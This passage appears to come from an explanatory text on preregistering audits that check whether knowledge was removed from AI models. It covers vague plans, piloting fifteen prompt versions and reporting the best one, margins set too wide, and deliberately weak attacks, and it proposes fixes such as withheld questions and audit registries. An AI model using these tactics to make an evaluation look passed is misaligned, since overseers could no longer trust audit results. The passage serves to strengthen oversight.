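A plan that consists only of "We will run appropriate attacks and correct for multiple testing" leaves the auditor free to choose among all 96 results, even if it is dated before the results are known. The parties could test a plan by giving it to two analysts along with the same invented scores. If the analysts reach different verdicts, the plan is still too vague. Registering the analysis code and running it on invented scores would catch the same problem.

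An auditor could pilot fifteen versions of a prompt on the real questions, register only the best one, and then present its result as a first test. If the removal was perfect, a single prompt chosen without a pilot has about a 0.4% chance of reaching 67 correct answers. The best of fifteen independent versions has about a 6% chance, and it will probably do nearly as well when the auditor runs it again on the same questions. Requiring auditors to disclose their pilots relies on their honesty, so it's safer for the referee to withhold the questions until the auditor has registered the plan.

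Preregistration makes a margin hard to change, but the margin can still be unreasonable. With a margin of 30 points, a model could answer 97 of the 200 questions correctly, nearly twice as many as it would by guessing, and the auditor would still have to declare the knowledge absent. The preregistration timestamp would make that conclusion look more credible. The plan should state who chose the margin and why.

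An audit plan can be registered in full detail and still contain only weak attacks, which an auditor might choose in order to get more work from the developer. Readers often can't tell whether this is a risk. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside organisations on whether they explained how the auditors were chosen and paid. The average score was 0.15 out of 2, and 17 of the reports scored zero.

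Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and to define the test criteria themselves instead of using ones the company picked. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The registry would help prevent such shopping if it listed every audit from the day the audit started. If a developer hired three firms and published one report, the registry would then show two audits with no published report.
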